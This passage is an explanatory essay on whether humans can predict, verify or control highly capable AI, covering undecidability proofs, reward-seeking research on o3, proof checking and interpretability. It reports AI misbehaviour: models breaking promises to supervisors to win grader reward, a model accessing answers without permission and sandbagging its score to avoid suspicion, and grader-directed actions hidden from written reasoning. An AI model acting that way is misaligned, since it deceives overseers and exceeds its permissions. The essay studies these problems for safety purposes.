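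Yampolskiy accepts part of this. He says people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps, and can still make statistical predictions that are better than random. He nevertheless concludes that, because of unpredictability, completely safe AI will never be possible. That doesn't follow from his proof, which concerns only whether people can predict exactly which actions a system will take. They could know that its actions will be safe without knowing exactly what they will be.

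However, safety is much harder to establish than legality. Whether a chess move is legal depends only on the rules and the position on the board, but whether an order for chemicals is safe depends on what happens to them afterwards, and perhaps on the rest of the system's plan. So people need either a definition of acceptable actions that they can check at the time or a reason to trust the plan.

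An AI that designs a more capable successor has the same problem. Arbital points out that the AI must approve the design without knowing what the successor will observe or do. Anything the AI proves about the successor has to hold for every action the successor might take.

### Relying on a known goal

Knowing an AI system's goal would be a reason to trust its plan. But in an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people can't know that a system's goals are right without first knowing what it will work towards. They therefore consider giving an AI the right goals less fundamental than the "prediction problem", which is to predict whether running the system will lead to outcomes in some target set, such as those in which humanity survives.

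People can know that AlphaGo will try to win without predicting its next move. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that this objection assumes people already know the system's goal, which is what they need to find out on any of three views of goals. If a goal is only a summary of what a system tends to do, people have to know what it will do before they can know its goal. If a goal is something the system learned in training, it may have learned the wrong one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. When the robot is released with a pot of red paint, it paints the floor, because it had learned to prefer red ground. If engineers could write the goal directly into the system, knowing the goal would solve the problem, but they don't know how to do this for the systems most likely to become generally intelligent.

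This is a good objection to treating a superintelligence like a chess program, but a less convincing one to treating goals as summaries of behaviour. A chess rating also summarises past results, and it still predicts new games. Such predictions are not circular, but they become less reliable as the new conditions differ more from the old ones. A system with far more power than it had during testing would be in very different conditions.

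Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that the prediction problem may have no solution at all:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before deliberating.
2. If a method existed for predicting whether a sufficiently intelligent system is safe, the system could use it to predict the results of its own deliberations about unsafe actions with certainty.
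3. So no such method can exist.

They defend the second premise by arguing that the method would have to be simpler than the system, and that a sufficiently intelligent system can use anything much simpler than itself. The first premise is the weakest. They say they have no argument for it from first principles and rely on its intuitive plausibility.

If the "result" is the exact decision, the intuition is strong but the second premise fails, because a chess program can establish that its next move will be legal before it determines which move to make. If the "result" is only whether the decision will be safe, the first premise fails, because a program that can choose only from a list of approved actions can determine in advance that its choice will be on the list. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that a truly intelligent system would be able to reconsider the list, but that would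 assume that no intelligent system can have fixed limits, which is close to what they set out to prove.

They also concede that their argument doesn't rule out probable predictions, such as when people are fairly sure, without much reflection, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They doubt that probable safety is good enough when the stakes are so high, and they want any method that relies on such predictions to have a proven margin of error. They also cite a theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls. They infer that anything able to control a superintelligence might be as complex and dangerous as the superintelligence.

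That inference is too strong. A controller needs to represent only the differences that require different responses. A thermostat responds the same way to every arrangement of air molecules at 18 °C, so it can be far simpler than the air in the room. Whether something simple could control a superintelligence depends on whether a few observable signs reliably distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour.

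### What training instils

Developers do not write a language model's goals directly. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated process, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it believes the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second outcome reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically on tasks where the grader rewards what the developers intended, so training on those tasks can't select between them.

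*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which is getting a high reward by doing something unintended. Suppose a model could cheat on a programming task but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The model is seeking reward without reward hacking. It behaves well, but it might lose its reason to do so if the grader were removed.

Højmark and colleagues tested which of the two kinds a model was by changing its beliefs and observing whether its behaviour changed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A model that follows its developers should break the promise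 more often when it believes the leadership wants the task finished, while a reward-seeker should break it more often when it believes the grader rewards finishing it.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version also sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the trend was stronger in some than others.

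The researchers put beliefs about a grader's preferences into training documents because a model that reads about those preferences in its instructions may suspect a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A reward-seeking model can therefore give a reassuring answer when asked whom it would obey.

These results don't establish that the released o3 is a reward-seeker, because its developers trained it further. The effect also may not generalize to other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why the results differed.

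In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If training covers 100 equally common kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them is reinforced in 1% of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of it. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a simpler model.

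But trying to do what the developers intended also works on every task that the grader scores correctly. So variety alone doesn't explain why a model would learn one rather than the other, though the grader's mistakes might. If the grader rewards the wrong thing on 2% of tasks, a perfect reward-seeker gets full marks, while a model that always does what the developers intended gets 98%. That difference could matter over a long training run.

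OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training didn't cover. This is encouraging, because a model that had only memorised good answers would not have improved so widely. But a model that only sought reward would also do well if it recognised the benchmarks as tests. To tell which goal a model has learned, people need to see how it behaves in situations where different goals lead to different behaviour. For a superintelligence, some of the most important of these situations might be too dangerous to create.

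### Guarantees for every program

Developers could avoid the question of goals if they had a program that could examine any AI system and say whether it would harm people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove that no such checker is possible. Their argument has five steps:

1. Suppose a checker called Harm(R, D) always correctly says whether program R will harm people when it receives data D.
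2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and does something harmful if T ever finishes.
3. T only calculates and cannot affect the outside world, so HaltHarm harms people if T finishes and is harmless if T runs forever.
4. By examining HaltHarm, the checker would therefore reveal whether T finishes, for any T and I.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every T and I. So the checker cannot exist.

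Turing's result relies on the same argument as the box with two lights. A program could run a supposed predictor of its own behaviour and then do the opposite of what it predicted.

Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input. They conclude that no algorithm can guarantee its containment, and that in practice people would have to accept some rate of error, however small.

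The theorem is correct, but it applies to a checker that must work for every program. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out that developers need to check only the particular program they want to run. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about calculators. Engineers build reliable ones, even though no procedure can decide for every program whether it will behave like a calculator.

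Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They say engineers can verify only highly restricted classes of programs, and that a superintelligence could not belong to such a class because it would take in the state of the whole world and its programming language would allow any computation. CSER replies that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, even if it surpasses people at every task they normally face.

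Developers might not need to go that far. A system could run arbitrary programs safely if their results could never trigger a harmful action. Developers could also stop each program after a fixed number of steps. Turing's result would then no longer apply, because it is easy to find out whether T finishes within a million steps by running it for that many. Developers would still face the practical problem of proving something useful about a very large and complicated system.

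*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) shows how large that problem can be. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle check its output for all 2^L possible inputs. But an input of only 1,000 bits, about the length of a short sentence, would require roughly 10³⁰¹ checks.

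They suggest building systems from parts that developers have proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. They also describe an easier method, in which a second program, the judge, checks each output as it appears, along with the input that produced it. If the judge rejects the output, the system gives a harmless default answer instead. The system therefore gives only answers that the judge approves, whatever happens inside the network.

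This proves only that the judge approved the output. The judge is easy to write if the rule is that a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Nobody knows how to write one that detects every harmful plan, and Melo and colleagues accept that this is the main difficulty in practice. Their method requires people to define exactly what they want from the system instead of predicting what it will do.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that undecidability makes perfect alignment mathematically impossible, and they suggest having AI agents with different aims restrain one another. If their theorem is about the class of all sufficiently general systems, it doesn't show that every system in that class is unsafe. Their experiment measured how language models' opinions shifted in ten ethical debates, which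 is little evidence of whether such agents could restrain a superintelligence.

### Results that people can check

People can sometimes use a system's work safely without knowing how the system produced it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the proof even if they could never have predicted it and don't know what goals the models had.

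A Lean proof establishes only its formal statement, so people still have to check that the statement expresses the conjecture they meant. This is usually much easier than finding the proof, but it can be harder with software. For example, if a developer asks for a program that sorts a list and requires only a proof that its output is always in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the requirement. The developer also has to require that the output cont
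ains the same items as the input.

Most work that people would want from a superintelligence has no such test. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between the two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and the researchers' estimate of 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

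The figure for people matters more for control, because people would have to judge the research an AI proposed. If three people decided by majority vote and their mistakes were independent, they would match the labels about 87% of the time. But people who have read the same papers will tend to make the same mistakes. The labels are also only experts' opinions, so if a research idea is wrong in a way no expert has thought of, every judge could agree on it and be mistaken.

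People can check a proof before using it, but a government may only find out whether an economic plan works by carrying it out. If the plan does lasting damage, even a reliable test of the result comes too late to prevent it. Checking the result also doesn't show what else the system did. An AI could supply a correct proof while copying files it had no permission to read.

Even a plausible score can be misleading. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

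### Looking inside the system

In that case, the model's written reasoning revealed what had happened. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is the easiest way to learn why they did something. But the text can be incomplete. In tests for reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of cases and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of cases, the models aimed an action at the grader without mentioning it in their reasoning. The researchers also report evidence from other models that some reasoning about graders appears only in the network's internal activity.

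Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity to find out how it produces its outputs. One common tool is a probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers inside the network. In their 2026 work on planetary orbits, Liu and colleagues could read the gravitational force almost perfectly from one model's internal activity. But they already knew Newton's law, so they knew what to look for and could check the answer. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a model is trying to do what its developers intended.

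Mehta's 2026 study of AlphaFold 2 also depended on outside knowledge, because only experiments on the proteins themselves showed where the study's method had worked and failed. There might be no such independent evidence about a superintelligence's goals.

Finding information in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. A model might represent whether a grader is present without this affecting its answers. As with the barometer, researchers have to intervene to find out. If they erase the information and the answers stay the same, the information probably wasn't the cause, although the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues also intervened, by changing a model's beliefs through training. Their experiment is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the late o3's behaviour. It doesn't show where in the network those beliefs are, and it tests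 only the conflict the researchers thought of.

It is even harder to show that a system has no harmful goal. Researchers can plant goals in test models and measure how often a method finds them. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new system has a harmful goal, and their method finds 70% of planted ones and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%.

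If the method finds only 30% of such goals, the chance falls to 15%. This lower detection rate may be more realistic for a superintelligence, because a goal that arises on its own in training could look very different from the ones researchers planted.

A full account of how an AI system works internally would be more useful than any number of behavioural tests, because it could show what the system would do in situations too dangerous to create. Current methods provide only parts of such an account, which can reveal a particular problem but can't yet be used to show that a large model is free of problems.

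Because the different kinds of knowledge fail in different circumstances, people who lack one may be able to rely on another.

| What people know | What it secures | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The system's exact actions | People can object to a step before it happens, if they understand its effects | They can't predict every action of a smarter system, and a copy helps only if it receives the same inputs |
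| Its goal | People can foresee what the system will work towards, even by unfamiliar means | Good behaviour in training is consistent with several goals |
| A proved property of all its actions | The property holds whatever the system decides to do | Someone has to define the property exactly, and proofs about large systems are very hard |
| That a particular result is correct | People can use the result without trusting the system | Many results have no reliable test, or can be tested only after the damage is done |
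| Its inner mechanism | People can tell why it behaves well and whether it would continue to under new conditions | Current methods mostly find what researchers already know to look for |
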